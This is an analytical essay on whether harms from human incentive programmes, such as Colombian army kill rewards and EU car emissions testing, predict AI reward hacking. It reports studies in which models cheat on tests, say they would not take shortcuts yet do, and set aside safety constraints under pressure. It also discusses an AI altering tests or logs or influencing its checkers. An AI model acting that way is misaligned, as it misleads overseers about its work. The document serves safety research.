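# Do the harms of human-run optimization predict the harms of more capable AI optimizers?

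## What it means to carry findings from human-run programmes to AI

Organizations often steer people by a measured target, such as the share of crimes a police force solves or a hospital's waiting times. This often works, but people can also meet a target in ways that damage things nobody was measuring, and in some programmes the damage grew as the organization pushed harder. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also pursue measured targets, and writers on AI safety regularly cite the human record as a warning about them. It is not obvious whether the record supports that warning, because a highly capable AI system differs from a workforce under pressure in at least one important way: it can search through far more options.

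The harms that follow when people are given stronger incentives do not necessarily predict the harms that follow when an AI optimizer becomes more capable, even though both changes increase the optimization pressure on the target. For example, an employment agency might pay its staff for every client they place in a job, then double the bonus. The staff now have more reason to fudge records, but they have the same working week and contacts as before, and they already knew which records they could fudge. If the agency instead gives the work to an AI system and then upgrades it to compare a thousand times more ways of raising the placement count, the reward stays the same, but the system may find a method that no member of staff had thought of and no auditor had thought to forbid.

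The placement count is a *proxy*, a measured quantity that is rewarded in place of the *true goal*. The true goal is what the people who set the target want, including the parts they do not measure. Here, it is presumably that people who need help find work that lasts. An *omitted variable* is anything that matters to the true goal but does not appear in the target, such as whether the hardest-to-place clients get any attention. The *action space* is the set of actions open to whoever is pursuing the target, including those the overseers have not thought of. A *dose-response relation*, a term from toxicology, is how the amount of harm changes with the dose.

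### Two kinds of dose

*Optimization intensity* is how hard someone pushes to improve a proxy, and it can increase in two ways. One is to raise the *stakes*, the reward or penalty attached to the proxy. Evidence from human-run programmes mostly concerns stakes, because staff do not become dramatically more capable from one budget to the next. The other is to raise *search power*, the number of strategies an optimizer can find and compare. AI experiments usually vary search power.

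*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) presents an economic model in which a statistician builds a scoring formula from unmanipulated past data and publishes it. Future applicants can then manipulate the features that the formula uses. If the formula puts a weight β on a feature, and shifting that feature by an amount a costs the applicant (c/2)a², the applicant's best choice is a = β/c, and the resulting score is too high by β²/c. Doubling the weight therefore doubles the manipulation and quadruples the error.

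That dose-response relation for stakes holds only because the model fixes the list of features that applicants can shift and assumes that the statistician knows the cost of shifting each one. With that knowledge, the statistician can even compute the cheating in advance and subtract it. More search power undermines both assumptions. An applicant who finds a way to manipulate a feature at a tenth of the cost will do ten times as much of it, even if the stakes stay the same. The formula does not cover an applicant who finds a route outside the model, however much data there is on β.

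AI agents that use software tools are a concrete case of a widening action space. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) assume that each tool adds at least one aspect of quality that can go wrong, and that each pair of interacting tools adds at least one more. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 aspects and a hundred tools at least 5,050. Unless the amount of checking grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of aspects that anyone checks falls towards zero, even if the reward gets no bigger. The argument counts all aspects equally, whether or not they matter, so falling coverage alone does not show how much harm to expect.

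There is also some direct evidence that stakes may affect AI models differently from how they affect people. It comes from a study of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a proxy by exploiting its gaps instead of doing the intended task. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted detectable ways to cheat in text games and puzzles and tested five models on them. In some runs they told the model only to win; in others they promised reward and punishment, or said they would replace the model if it failed. The rate of cheating barely changed, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under the heavier threats. Making the puzzles harder did raise the rate for most models. Each combination of model, game and type of prompt had ten runs, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the threats.

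Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found something similar with coding tasks whose tests contradicted their written specifications, so a model could pass every test only by cheating. Across 600 attempts by five models, pressure had no statistically significant effect on cheating after correction for multiple testing. Pressure apparently had more effect on what models said they would do. When the same researchers had asked models whether they would take a shortcut, each step of pressure raised the odds of a yes by 40%.

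The evidence is mixed. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that recognized a safety constraint, set it aside under pressure and composed a justification for doing so, even though both the goal and the constraint were clear. A threat in a prompt is also a poor stand-in for a bonus, because nothing happens to the model afterwards, whatever it does. The reward used to train a model is probably the closer analogue.

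### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Two "laws" come up in almost every discussion of this subject, and their original wording matters. The first is from the social scientist Donald Campbell, who wrote in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more likely its use is to distort the very activities that people wanted it to track.

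Campbell's law is a dose-response claim: the more that is at stake in decisions based on a measure, the more the measure is corrupted. Campbell compared two sets of figures from Chicago. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, and people distrusted the results despite elaborate precautions against fraud. The census had few such precautions, but nobody had used it for political decisions until shortly before he wrote, and people trusted it. Campbell thought they were right to. The comparison is a good one, but it covers only two cases, and Campbell admitted that most of the evidence for the law was anecdotal.

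The economist Charles Goodhart formulated Goodhart's law in a 1975 paper about British monetary policy. As *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts, he and a colleague had investigated whether the money supply predicted output and prices, and the early results suggested a fairly stable relationship. Goodhart's law is that a statistical regularity of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know it from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase, which Manheim (2020) quotes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

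In both versions, pressure is either on or off, so we can't infer from them whether doubling the pressure would double the damage. A correlation can also collapse without causing harm. When a central bank's indicator stops working, the bank loses a useful instrument, which may or may not hurt anyone.

Campbell's law is the one to cite for growing harm, and some economists apply it directly to AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) quotes it and argues that when an agent's options expand faster than human oversight, the agent can optimize the measured reward while the underlying reality gets worse. That may well be true, but Campbell's examples are not evidence about it, because they concern how heavily people rely on an indicator, not how far an agent's options exceed its supervisors' oversight.

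### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four things that can go wrong when someone optimizes a proxy:

- In the regressional variant, choosing whatever scores highest also means choosing whatever has the largest error in its favour. Height goes with skill at basketball, but the tallest people alive are unlikely to be the best players.
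- In the extremal variant, pushing the proxy to extreme values leads into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in a gale beyond its design limits, just when the damage is worst.
- In the causal variant, acting on the proxy breaks the link that made it informative. A teacher who alters the marks raises the grades, and nobody has learned anything.
- In the adversarial variant, somebody with different goals exploits the proxy. The stock example, possibly a legend, is the bounty that British officials in India offered for dead cobras, which led people to breed them.

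More search and higher stakes affect these variants differently. An optimizer with no motive to cheat can fall into the regressional and extremal variants simply by comparing more options and taking the top one. Stakes matter most in the adversarial variant, where the bounty gives people a reason to breed cobras. Even there, motive isn't enough. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formal version of the cobra story, the agent has to search for a cause that the regulator never observed, or had always seen held constant, and then change it.

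How harm grows with search is a separate question with no single answer. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results in which the outcome depends on the tails of the true goal and of the proxy's error, meaning how often each takes extreme values. If the true goal has the heavier tail, harder optimization stays useful. As the error's tail becomes relatively heavier, further optimization becomes useless and eventually harmful. These three cases can look alike when optimization is weak. Some theorists go further and argue that a more capable agent need not do more harm.

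### When a finding travels

Philosophers of science know this sort of problem from medicine, where the evidence often comes from rats. The standard philosophical treatment is Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Russo explains in a review of the book, *Comparative process tracing* (2009), that extrapolation in Steel's sense means carrying a causal finding from one population to another when we cannot assume the two are alike.

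Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats, though researchers had not found the same effect in mice. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them carried hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, so it was unclear whether people respond like rats or like mice. Trott describes in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* how researchers settled the question by comparing how the three species metabolize the poison. The first stage is much the same in all three, but at the second stage mice break the poison down very effectively, whereas rats and humans do not. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats are the better guide to humans without feeding aflatoxin to people.

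On this account, a finding about one system applies to another when both share the mechanism behind it. Steel calls the problem with this the *extrapolator's circle*. To know that rats are a good model for how a poison affects humans, a researcher needs to know how the poison works in humans, and a researcher who already knows that doesn't need the rats. Steel proposes comparing the two mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ, preferably at a late stage that every effect must pass through.

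Even when a finding from human-run programmes carries over to AI, it shows that a cause has an effect in the same direction in both, but not that the effect is equally large. The inference also requires that the different ways the cause produces its effect don't work against each other. Targets often fail this condition, because a larger bonus can make some staff cheat and others do the job better.

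Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, adds a more serious limitation. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and had already developed cancer, and the task was to connect the two. Policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something that has not yet happened. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region. Whether they will do so in another depends on whether people there hang them over beds or fish with them, and statistics from a place that has never had free nets cannot show how people will use them.

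Forecasts about AI systems more capable than any that exist are in this second position. Khosrowi suggests two partial remedies. One is to test parts of the mechanism separately, such as by trying the insecticide on local mosquitoes. Controlled experiments on today's models can serve this purpose for AI. The other is to ask the people concerned what they would do. This looks unpromising for AI, because in Ozer and Nti's study GPT-5.6 Sol never endorsed a shortcut when asked, and then cheated in 86% of its coding tasks.

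### Three tests for each case

This suggests three tests to put to any human-run programme before treating it as evidence about AI.

Following Steel, we can check whether the mechanism is the same by comparing the human and AI cases close to the harm, where an action scores well on the proxy, damages an omitted variable, and is chosen anyway. If employees and AI systems both make that choice, it matters less that employees make it out of greed or fear and AI systems make it as a result of training. If the human harm depended on something earlier in the causal chain that the AI system lacks, such as a commander's threats, the case is weak evidence about AI.

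Whether findings from human-run programmes apply to AI depends partly on whether the new optimizer stays within the range already observed. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) notes that going beyond the data generally works well when the mechanism is known, as when engineers use a constant measured in a laboratory to launch a rocket, and is much harder otherwise. Doubling a bonus extends a quantity that already varies in the data, whereas a strategy nobody had thought of differs in a way the data do not cover. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Ord (2024) uses the term hyperpolation for estimating a function in a dimension along which the existing data do not vary. A programme can supply excellent data on stakes but contain no variation in search power, so using it to predict the effects of greater search power would be hyperpolation.

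Whether a finding about human-run programmes carries over to AI depends partly on whether the same checks on harm are in place. A poison that gives rats cancer doesn't give it to mice, because a later step in the mouse's body clears the poison. Institutions also have checks, many of which nobody designed as safeguards. For example, a fraud that needs twenty people may fail because one of them talks. Campbell described a teaching experiment in Texarkana in which contractors whose pay depended on test scores taught pupils the answers to the test, and an outside evaluator caught them.

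Some of these checks may be missing with AI, or may work differently. In half of the attempts in their coding study, Ozer and Nti told the model that a human auditor would review every file change, but the effect on cheating was not statistically significant after correction. In a follow-up, however, adding one sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests eliminated cheating in all 280 attempts. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, which would let a system optimize freely inside formally verified limits, would in effect add a new check of this kind. A mathematical proof would replace some of the checking that auditors and uneasy colleagues do in an institution.

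## Colombia's army: rewards for killing guerrillas and the murder of civilians

Between 2003 and 2008 the Colombian army rewarded its members for killing guerrillas, and many of them murdered civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these murders *falsos positivos*, or false positives. The case is useful because the stakes rose sharply and then fell, and because economists have compared places where the rewards probably mattered more with places where they mattered less.

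### Rewards, quotas and staged combat

Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002 after a campaign dominated by the war with two left-wing guerrilla groups, the FARC and the ELN. The army grew from about 160,000 soldiers to about 430,000 by the end of the decade. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) describes informal rewards for fighting that began soon after Uribe took office, including money, leave, medals and promotions. One soldier told a United Nations investigator that a killing earned 15 days' holiday, and that soldiers tried to earn this leave as important holidays approached.

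A secret directive of November 2005 added a schedule of payments for killing or capturing members of illegal armed groups. The payments were meant for civilian informants, but the directive did not explicitly exclude soldiers, and some soldiers collected them. The directive limited the number of rewards for top leaders but not for rank-and-file members. Superiors did not have to authorize an operation beforehand, and soldiers could justify a killing with intelligence produced afterwards.

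The proxy was the number of guerrillas reported killed, and the true goal was a safer country. It was largely the killers who reported whether the dead had been guerrillas. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a rule from the economics of pay that warns against this arrangement, which is never to pay for performance when the same person both diagnoses the problem and cures it.

Soldiers typically chose people they knew were not guerrillas, such as petty criminals, homeless people and people with mental illnesses. They abducted the victims or lured them to remote places, killed them and put weapons on the bodies. The staging was sometimes careless. One victim had the right boot on the left foot, and another had a finger on the trigger of a gun that had never fired.

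The Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP) is a court created under Colombia's 2016 peace accord. In November 2026 it announced that it had established the circumstances of 2,702 such murders committed between 2002 and 2008, with a peak of 856 in 2007, according to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026). Its wider count of named victims, which covers 1990 to 2016, rose that month from 7,837 to 7,961, according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026).

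The pressure for kills was often explicit. JEP (2025) found that commanders on the Caribbean coast ranked units by kills. From 2005, the service records of one brigade's unit commanders contained a minimum number of kills, and later a requirement to beat the previous year's results by 20% and then by 10%, whatever the unit's size or purpose. JEP examined 796 combat deaths reported by 19 units in the region and found that 604 (76%) had been falsely reported as combat deaths. The number of victims in that investigation rose from 53 in 2005 to 183 in 2006 and 257 in 2007.

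From those figures, higher quotas appear to have led to more murders, but the number of victims grew much faster than the quotas did. The quotas were only part of the cause. Commanders were also creating new units in those years, and officers with experience of the murders were moving between units.

### A model of real and faked results

Economists usually analyze this problem with the multitasking model, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. An agent divides effort between several tasks, and the employer pays according to an imperfect measure of their value. Stronger incentives lead the agent to put more effort into whatever raises the measure, whether or not it is useful. In the version that Acemoglu and colleagues built for Colombia, an officer can put effort into killing guerrillas or killing civilians, and weaker local courts make it easier to pass off the civilians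 as guerrillas.

A simplified version, which leaves out much of theirs, shows how it works. Let *g* be the officer's real results and *f* the faked ones, *b* the reward for each result that counts, and *θ* the chance that a fake passes. Each kind of result gets harder to produce as the officer produces more of it. The officer maximizes

b(g + θf) − g²/2 − f²/2

One more real result earns *b* and costs *g*, so the officer stops at g = b. One more fake earns θb on average and costs *f*, so the officer stops at f = θb. Doubling the reward therefore doubles both the real results and the murders. Halving θ, the chance that a fake passes, halves the murders and leaves the real results unchanged, so stronger courts seem to have no downside.

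In this model, harm rises smoothly with the reward, without the sudden jumps seen in some AI experiments. The full model is more complicated, because deaths grow exponentially with effort, honest operations also kill some civilians by accident, and time spent on one kind of killing may make the other harder. Raising the reward still never leads an officer who fakes nothing to start. A change in the courts can, and if the two kinds of effort compete, strong enough courts stop deliberate faking altogether.

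The simplified version of the model cannot be quite right, because it implies that fakes never exceed half of all reported kills, even if every fake passes. The share in JEP's Caribbean sample was 76%. The model can produce that share only if murdering a civilian takes the officer less than a third of the effort and risk of killing a guerrilla in combat. That is easy to believe, since guerrillas shoot back and were withdrawing to remoter areas during these years.

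### Comparing 893 municipalities

Acemoglu and colleagues tested the model with yearly data on 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. Their counts of false positives come from CINEP, a Jesuit research centre that gathers press articles and reports from local organizations, especially the clergy. The average municipality had 0.010 false-positive incidents a year before 2003, 0.132 from 2003 to 2008 and 0.007 afterwards. The army nearly tripled in size, which might explain a threefold rise but not a thirteenfold one, and the rate fell while the army was still large. Combat incidents that killed real guerrillas rose only slightly, from 0.41 a year to 0.44, and the number of guerrillas killed in them fell.

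A national before-and-after comparison has no control group, so anything else that changed in 2003 could explain a rise in false positives. The researchers therefore used two differences between municipalities to test whether false positives rose more where the model predicts a larger response.

The first was the rank of the local commanders. Generals normally led brigades, but the army was growing faster than it could promote generals, so it put colonels in charge of some brigades. Promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career, so a colonel had more to gain from a high kill count. A subordinate in one brigade confessed that its colonel set killing goals and wanted to top the national list. After a general took over and began investigating, reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60. For each municipality, the researchers calculated the share of brigades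 under colonels, giving more weight to brigades that covered more people. They worked out the commanders' ranks partly from archived copies of the army's website.

The second difference was the quality of the local courts. The researchers measured this by the share of complaints to the official body that disciplines public servants that concerned judicial officials, from 1995 to 1999. Because the measure is a share, a municipality doesn't look better than it is just because people there rarely complain about anyone. The complaints also predate the rewards, so the rewards could not have influenced the measure.

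The estimates below come from regressions that also control for permanent differences between municipalities, national changes from year to year, and different trends in places with, for example, more poverty or more coca. The outcome is the logarithm of one plus the number of incidents. Each figure shows how much higher the outcome was, relative to other years in the data, where courts were weaker or colonels commanded more of the brigades. Standard errors are in brackets.

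| | 2002 | 2003–2008 (rewards in force) | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, weaker courts | −0.003 (0.057) | 0.162 (0.040) | 0.011 (0.048) |
| False positives, more colonels | −0.007 (0.015) | 0.032 (0.016) | 0.000 (0.012) |
| Real guerrilla deaths, weaker courts | 0.092 (0.146) | −0.086 (0.101) | −0.102 (0.135) |
| Real guerrilla deaths, more colonels | −0.002 (0.047) | 0.042 (0.027) | −0.002 (0.025) |

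False positives rose more in both kinds of place while the rewards were in force. There was no sign of a difference in 2002, just before the rewards began, or in 2009, just after they ended. The third row helps to rule out the possibility that the civilians were simply caught up in heavier fighting. If they had been, weak courts should also have been associated with more guerrilla deaths, and they were not.

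The result for courts is more robust than the result for colonels. When the researchers let each municipality follow its own trend, the courts estimate hardly changed, but the colonels estimate shrank by 30% to 50% and remained statistically significant only when they modelled the incentives as rising gradually. Colonels also led almost no brigades in 2003 and 2004, so the colonels estimate depends mainly on the later years. Acemoglu and colleagues write that "these estimates do not correspond to causal effects", because something else that changed over the same years could have produced the pattern.

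The effects are also small compared with the national surge. The researchers calculate that replacing every colonel with a general would have prevented 6% to 7% of the false positives, and that raising every court to the best level would have prevented about 10%. Neither figure shows what would have happened without the rewards, because the method attributes every nationwide change to the year it happened. The study's best evidence therefore concerns a small part of the harm, and the case that the rewards caused the thirteenfold rise depends on the timeline.

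The study supports the claim that stronger incentives brought more murders, but we can't tell from it whether doubling the reward would double them. The researchers had no measure of how large the rewards were each year. They ran their regressions with the incentives switching on fully in 2003, and again with the incentives growing steadily until 2008, and both versions fit the data almost equally well.

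In 2008, the press reported that the army had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town next to Bogotá. The government then changed the directive on rewards, removed senior officers and set up a specialized unit of prosecutors. False positives almost disappeared, even though colonels commanded a larger share of brigades than before, which suggests that inexperienced colonels alone were not the cause. Since the government cut rewards and increased scrutiny at about the same time, we can't tell which mattered more.

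The extra pressure does not seem to have improved security. Where colonels commanded more of the brigades, attacks by guerrillas and paramilitaries did not fall relative to other places, and the army attacked these groups less often. Guerrilla attacks fell by about two thirds nationwide, but the comparison between municipalities can't show whether the rewards contributed to that, and it gives no reason to think so.

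### Weakening the courts

So far, officers have taken the chance that a fake passes as given, but they could also try to raise it by weakening the courts. In the simplified model, an officer who chooses the best *g* and *f* gets a payoff of b²(1 + θ²)/2. A small increase in *θ* is then worth θb² per unit, so doubling the reward makes weakening the courts four times as valuable to the officer. If officers act on this incentive, *θ* rises along with *b*, and the murders grow faster than the reward. In the full model, the incentive can disappear for officers who dislike risk strongly enough, because faked results make their rewards less predictable.

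Acemoglu and colleagues found some evidence that this happened. During the reward years, the share of complaints that concerned judicial officials rose by 1.5 percentage points more in municipalities where colonels led all the brigades than in those where generals did. The average share was about 7%, so this is a relative increase of about a fifth. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the murders. The same comparison shows a large difference in 2002, before the rewards began, which disappears only when the researchers remove outliers. Complaints can also rise because people become more willing to complain.

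Colombia's Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), a court, found that operations staff altered orders to make invented battles look legal, and that military units obstructed disciplinary inquiries. From early 2006 at the latest, bodies such as the Red Cross and the UN human rights office were reporting the killings to three brigade headquarters on the coast. Commanders dismissed the reports as "legal warfare". According to Europa Press' *La JEP señala a diez generales del Ejército de Colombia* (2026), JEP has also concluded that General Mario Montoya, who led the army from 2006 to 2008, set up ways of covering up the murders and took measures that only appeared to address them. Montoya has refused to accept responsibility, and the case is going to adversarial proceedings.

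### Applying the three tests

The killings resemble reward hacking in AI systems, because soldiers killed civilians to raise a count that didn't measure the harm. What led soldiers to do this resembles the AI case less closely. Members of one battalion, which the army had created for support tasks, told JEP that a commander's threat to remove anyone who failed to produce results was decisive in getting them to take part. That threat concerned soldiers' careers, as does the evidence on colonels, which is about promotion, and AI systems do not have careers. The evidence on courts is more likely to apply to AI, because it doesn't depend on why anyone wants a high count. An agent that wants one for any reason has more to gain from faking when fakes are accepted.

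The Colombian case provides little evidence about what happens when an optimizer can find a wider range of strategies. The stakes for soldiers rose, but the harmful action was already known, since CINEP's records of false positives go back to 1988. Soldiers did get better at it. JEP describes one battalion perfecting its methods as the pressure grew, and experienced personnel taking the practice to other units. But they were refining and spreading an old crime, which an informed overseer could have named in 2002. The data contain no comparable case of an agent finding a strategy its overseers had never considered.

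The remaining test concerns the checks on harm. Colombian officers, unlike the contractors in Campbell's Texarkana example, could weaken these checks by hiding evidence from the courts and obstructing inquiries. If an AI system can alter the tests or logs used to check its work, or influence the people who check it, it may be able to make a fake more likely to pass. A forecast that treats that chance as fixed will then underestimate the harm.

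## Europe's car emissions test: a certified limit and a growing gap on the road

In Colombia, the people who gained from a high count also did much of the counting. A natural remedy is to have someone else measure the proxy under fixed conditions before anyone gets credit for it. The European Union (EU) did roughly this with carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from new cars. Carmakers met the limit ahead of schedule, but emissions fell much less on the road than in the laboratory.

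### How a car got its official value

Until 2017, every new type of car got its CO2 value from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The car stood on a kind of treadmill, and a professional driver took it, with the air conditioning off, through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations meant to resemble city and highway driving. Technicians collected the exhaust and calculated the grams of CO2 per kilometre. A car on a treadmill meets no wind, so the laboratory set the machine's resistance using figures that the manufacturer supplied from a separate coasting test.

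The same test determined whether a car met the limits on other pollutants, and its results appeared on fuel-economy labels. Carmakers paid outside facilities to run it. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, note that these facilities may have had little reason to protect the test's integrity.

In 2007 the European Commission announced a binding CO2 standard, which became law in 2009. Each carmaker's new cars had to average no more than 130 grams per kilometre, weighted by sales. Heavier cars were allowed 4.6 more grams for every extra 100 kilograms. A company over the limit paid €5 per car for the first excess gram, rising to €95 per gram. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, calculates that a fleet at the 2007 average of 146 grams would have cost its maker €1,280 per car in fines, when the average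 car sold for €22,250.

Enforcement began in 2012 with 65% of each company's sales and covered all sales from 2015. France, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands also started taxing cars by their official CO2 values between 2008 and 2010. A great deal of money therefore depended on the official value, which was a proxy for the true goal of reducing CO2 from cars in use. Those emissions also depend on things the test left out, such as traffic, weather and air conditioning.

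### What happened on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, has tracked the difference since 2012. Burning a litre of fuel produces a known amount of CO2, so researchers can estimate a car's road emissions from its fuel records. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz et al., 2019) combined records for about 1.3 million cars in eight European countries. Its 15 sources included websites where drivers log fuel use, company fuel cards and magazine road tests. The gap, defined as the percentage by which road emissions exceed the official value, rose from about 8% for cars from 2001 to 39% for cars from 2017.

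Drivers who log every tank of fuel are not typical, but the gap grew in all 15 sources, and the largest German website gave similar results to a household survey designed to represent the German population. A steady bias in who keeps records would affect the size of the gap more than its growth.

*From Laboratory to Road International* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier edition of the series that put the gap at 42% in 2015. The later figure of 39% doesn't show that the gap fell, because the editions used different sets of sources. Within the 2019 edition, the gap was roughly level after 2015.

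The table below shows the EU averages. Tietge and colleagues estimated the road values by applying the gap among German drivers to the official EU average. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Year | Laboratory (g/km) | Road (g/km) | Difference (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 12 | 7% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 21 | 13% |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 35 | 27% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 44 | 37% |
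| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 44 | 37% |

The fall in the official value explains little of the growth in the percentage gap. If the difference between road and official emissions had stayed at 12 grams, the gap in 2017 would have been only 10%. Official emissions fell by 51 grams over the period and road emissions by 19, so the reduction on the road was well under half the official one.

Road emissions still fell, by 2 grams in the six years before 2007 and by 16 grams in the eight years after, so the standard and the new taxes probably did some good. In this respect the case is milder than Colombia's. The growing gap mostly shows how much of the promised reduction did not happen.

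### How carmakers widened the gap

Much of the gap came from choices that the rules allowed or did not clearly forbid. Reynaert and Sallee describe carmakers removing optional equipment from test cars to save weight, taping over seams in the bodywork, taking off side mirrors and overinflating the tyres. Independent testers who repeated the coasting test measured more resistance than manufacturers had declared. Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that laboratory tolerances and flexibilities accounted for more than half of the gap, and another that the resistance figures accounted for more than a third.

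Some of the gap arose without any manipulation of the test car, because hybrid engines and systems that switch the engine off when the car stops save more fuel in the laboratory than in ordinary driving. The gap for hybrids that don't plug in rose from 22% in 2004 to 47% in 2017. A carmaker choosing between two legitimate technologies had a reason to pick the one that did better in the test.

A *defeat device* is software that makes the engine behave differently during the test. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had installed such software in diesel cars. The cars met the limits on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. Nitrogen oxides are harmful to breathe, so the excess emissions directly harmed people. According to Reynaert, the investigations that followed showed that most European carmakers were breaking the limits on such pollutants.

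In its early years, the CO2 standard does not seem to have pushed buyers towards diesel engines, which emit about 20% less CO2 than petrol engines but more nitrogen oxides. In Reynaert's data for seven countries, diesels made up 56% of sales in both 2007 and 2011.

The policy study behind the CO2 standard listed technologies that carmakers could adopt, such as direct injection and better aerodynamics, and estimated what each would cost. It did not model gaming the test as a way to comply. Legislators had foreseen defeat devices, which EU law already banned, but regulators had no reliable way to detect them. The main check was a fixed, public sequence of speeds, which software can easily recognize.

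A certificate from this test could be accurate and still mislead. It showed how much a particular car, prepared in a particular way, emitted on a particular test cycle. It did not show what the same model would emit with its mirrors on, in the rain, or running different software. A formal proof about an AI system similarly depends on its assumptions.

### Did the standard cause the gaming?

The best data on timing come from a Dutch fuel-card company. Reynaert and Sallee analysed 24 million visits to the pump by 266,000 drivers, most of them in company cars. They compared cars by year of release, controlling for model, fuel type, distance driven, and the month and year of each visit. The gap was about 4 percentage points larger for cars released in 2006 than for cars released in 1998 or earlier, and about 41 points larger for cars released in 2014. They conclude that about 65% of the fuel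 savings measured in the laboratory since the policies began were false.

The gap was already growing before 2007, so part of the later growth may be unrelated to the policies. If the earlier trend had continued in a straight line, it would account for about a tenth of the growth between 2006 and 2014 in the Dutch data, and about a third of the growth between 2007 and 2015 in the German-based figures in the table. The rest of the growth coincided with the increase in stakes, but this does not prove that the stakes caused it.

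Reynaert and Sallee explain why their evidence isn't stronger. The Commission announced the standard eight years before it became fully binding, so there was no sudden change to study. Every carmaker started above the target, which left no unaffected companies for comparison. The weight allowance deliberately evened out the burden between carmakers, so there was also no useful variation in how strongly the standard affected them. They call their evidence suggestive, although they can't think of a plausible alternative explanation.

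The EU fines cannot fully explain the growing gap either. Most carmakers' official values already met the 2015 target in 2011, yet the average gap in the Dutch data grew from about 35% to 54% over the next three years. Likely reasons include national taxes and the tighter EU target that was due to follow.

Japan allows a cleaner comparison because its standard is set in steps. Researchers can compare cars just on either side of a threshold, where a small change in the official value matters a lot. Reynaert and Sallee cite a 2017 study by Tanaka that used these steps and found evidence of gaming. Together with the timing in Europe, this makes it likely that higher stakes caused a good part of the gap.

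Reynaert separates gaming from real improvement. Official emissions fell by 14% between 2007 and 2011, while the average car became slightly heavier and more powerful, so carmakers had not simply sold smaller cars. After the announcement, official emissions for a car of given size and power fell about 2.4 percentage points a year faster than before, but road emissions fell only about 0.7 points a year faster. Reynaert therefore attributes 70% of the extra improvement to gaming and 30% to better technology. The simplified model of the Colombian army also predicts a mixture of real and faked results.

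### Who gained and who lost

Tietge and colleagues estimate that the gap cost the buyer of a new car about €400 a year in unexpected fuel expenses. They also cite an estimate that 11 European governments lost about €10 billion in vehicle taxes in 2016.

Buyers may have benefited overall. Complying honestly would have been expensive, and carmakers would have passed part of the cost on in higher prices. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers saved more by avoiding these price rises than they lost by choosing cars based on false information, even if they fully believed the labels. The savings were often about ten times as large as the losses.

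That ratio is probably too favourable to gaming. In the simulations, a carmaker that could not game had to comply by shifting its sales towards more efficient models, which is particularly costly. The carmakers in Reynaert's data had improved their technology instead. Still, Reynaert's own simulations also found that stricter enforcement would have left both buyers and carmakers worse off, leaving aside the benefits of lower emissions.

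The loss fell mainly on people affected by climate change. Reynaert estimates that the standard cut actual emissions by 5%, against a target of 18%, and that the benefit was smaller than the cost to buyers and carmakers. Including side benefits, such as less congestion and less local pollution, makes the balance slightly positive. With better enforcement, the policy would have been clearly worthwhile.

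This pattern of gains helps explain why the checks were weak for so long. Buyers and carmakers had little reason to complain about the test, except for honest carmakers, whose competitors could meet the same target for less. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that a binding policy roughly triples what a single company gains by gaming when all the others are honest. A European Parliament evaluation, which Reynaert cites, held the car-producing member states responsible for failing to enforce the rules.

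### Why the American gap grew less

In a 2017 comparison of the EU, the United States, China and Japan, Tietge and colleagues found that the gap grew in all four between 2001 and 2014, and fastest in the EU. The EU's gap grew faster after it adopted its standard in 2009. In the United States, growth in the gap slowed after tougher standards took effect in 2012.

The researchers credit American enforcement. US regulators verify the coasting tests, retest cars from the production line, check cars already in use, and fine manufacturers that misstate fuel economy. The EU had no central authority that could order recalls or impose such fines. This fits the model from the Colombian case, in which stronger courts reduce faking.

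The comparison does not isolate the effect of enforcement, because the American target and test were also different. The target was easier, at the equivalent of 152 grams in 2016, and companies could trade credits with each other, so the stakes may also have been lower. China used the European test, and its gap also grew rapidly.

According to Tietge and colleagues, road emissions in 2014 exceeded the values used for regulation by about 31% in the United States and 37% in the EU. But US regulators knew about the gap, so they calculated a second, more realistic value for consumers from a broader set of driving conditions and used it to adjust their forecasts of what the standards would save.

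Even this system did not stop Volkswagen, whose software got its diesels through American tests for several years. Retesting catches a manufacturer that declared the wrong figures, but it is much less useful against a car whose software detects the test, unless someone also measures the car's emissions on the road.

### A better test, and a gap that grew again

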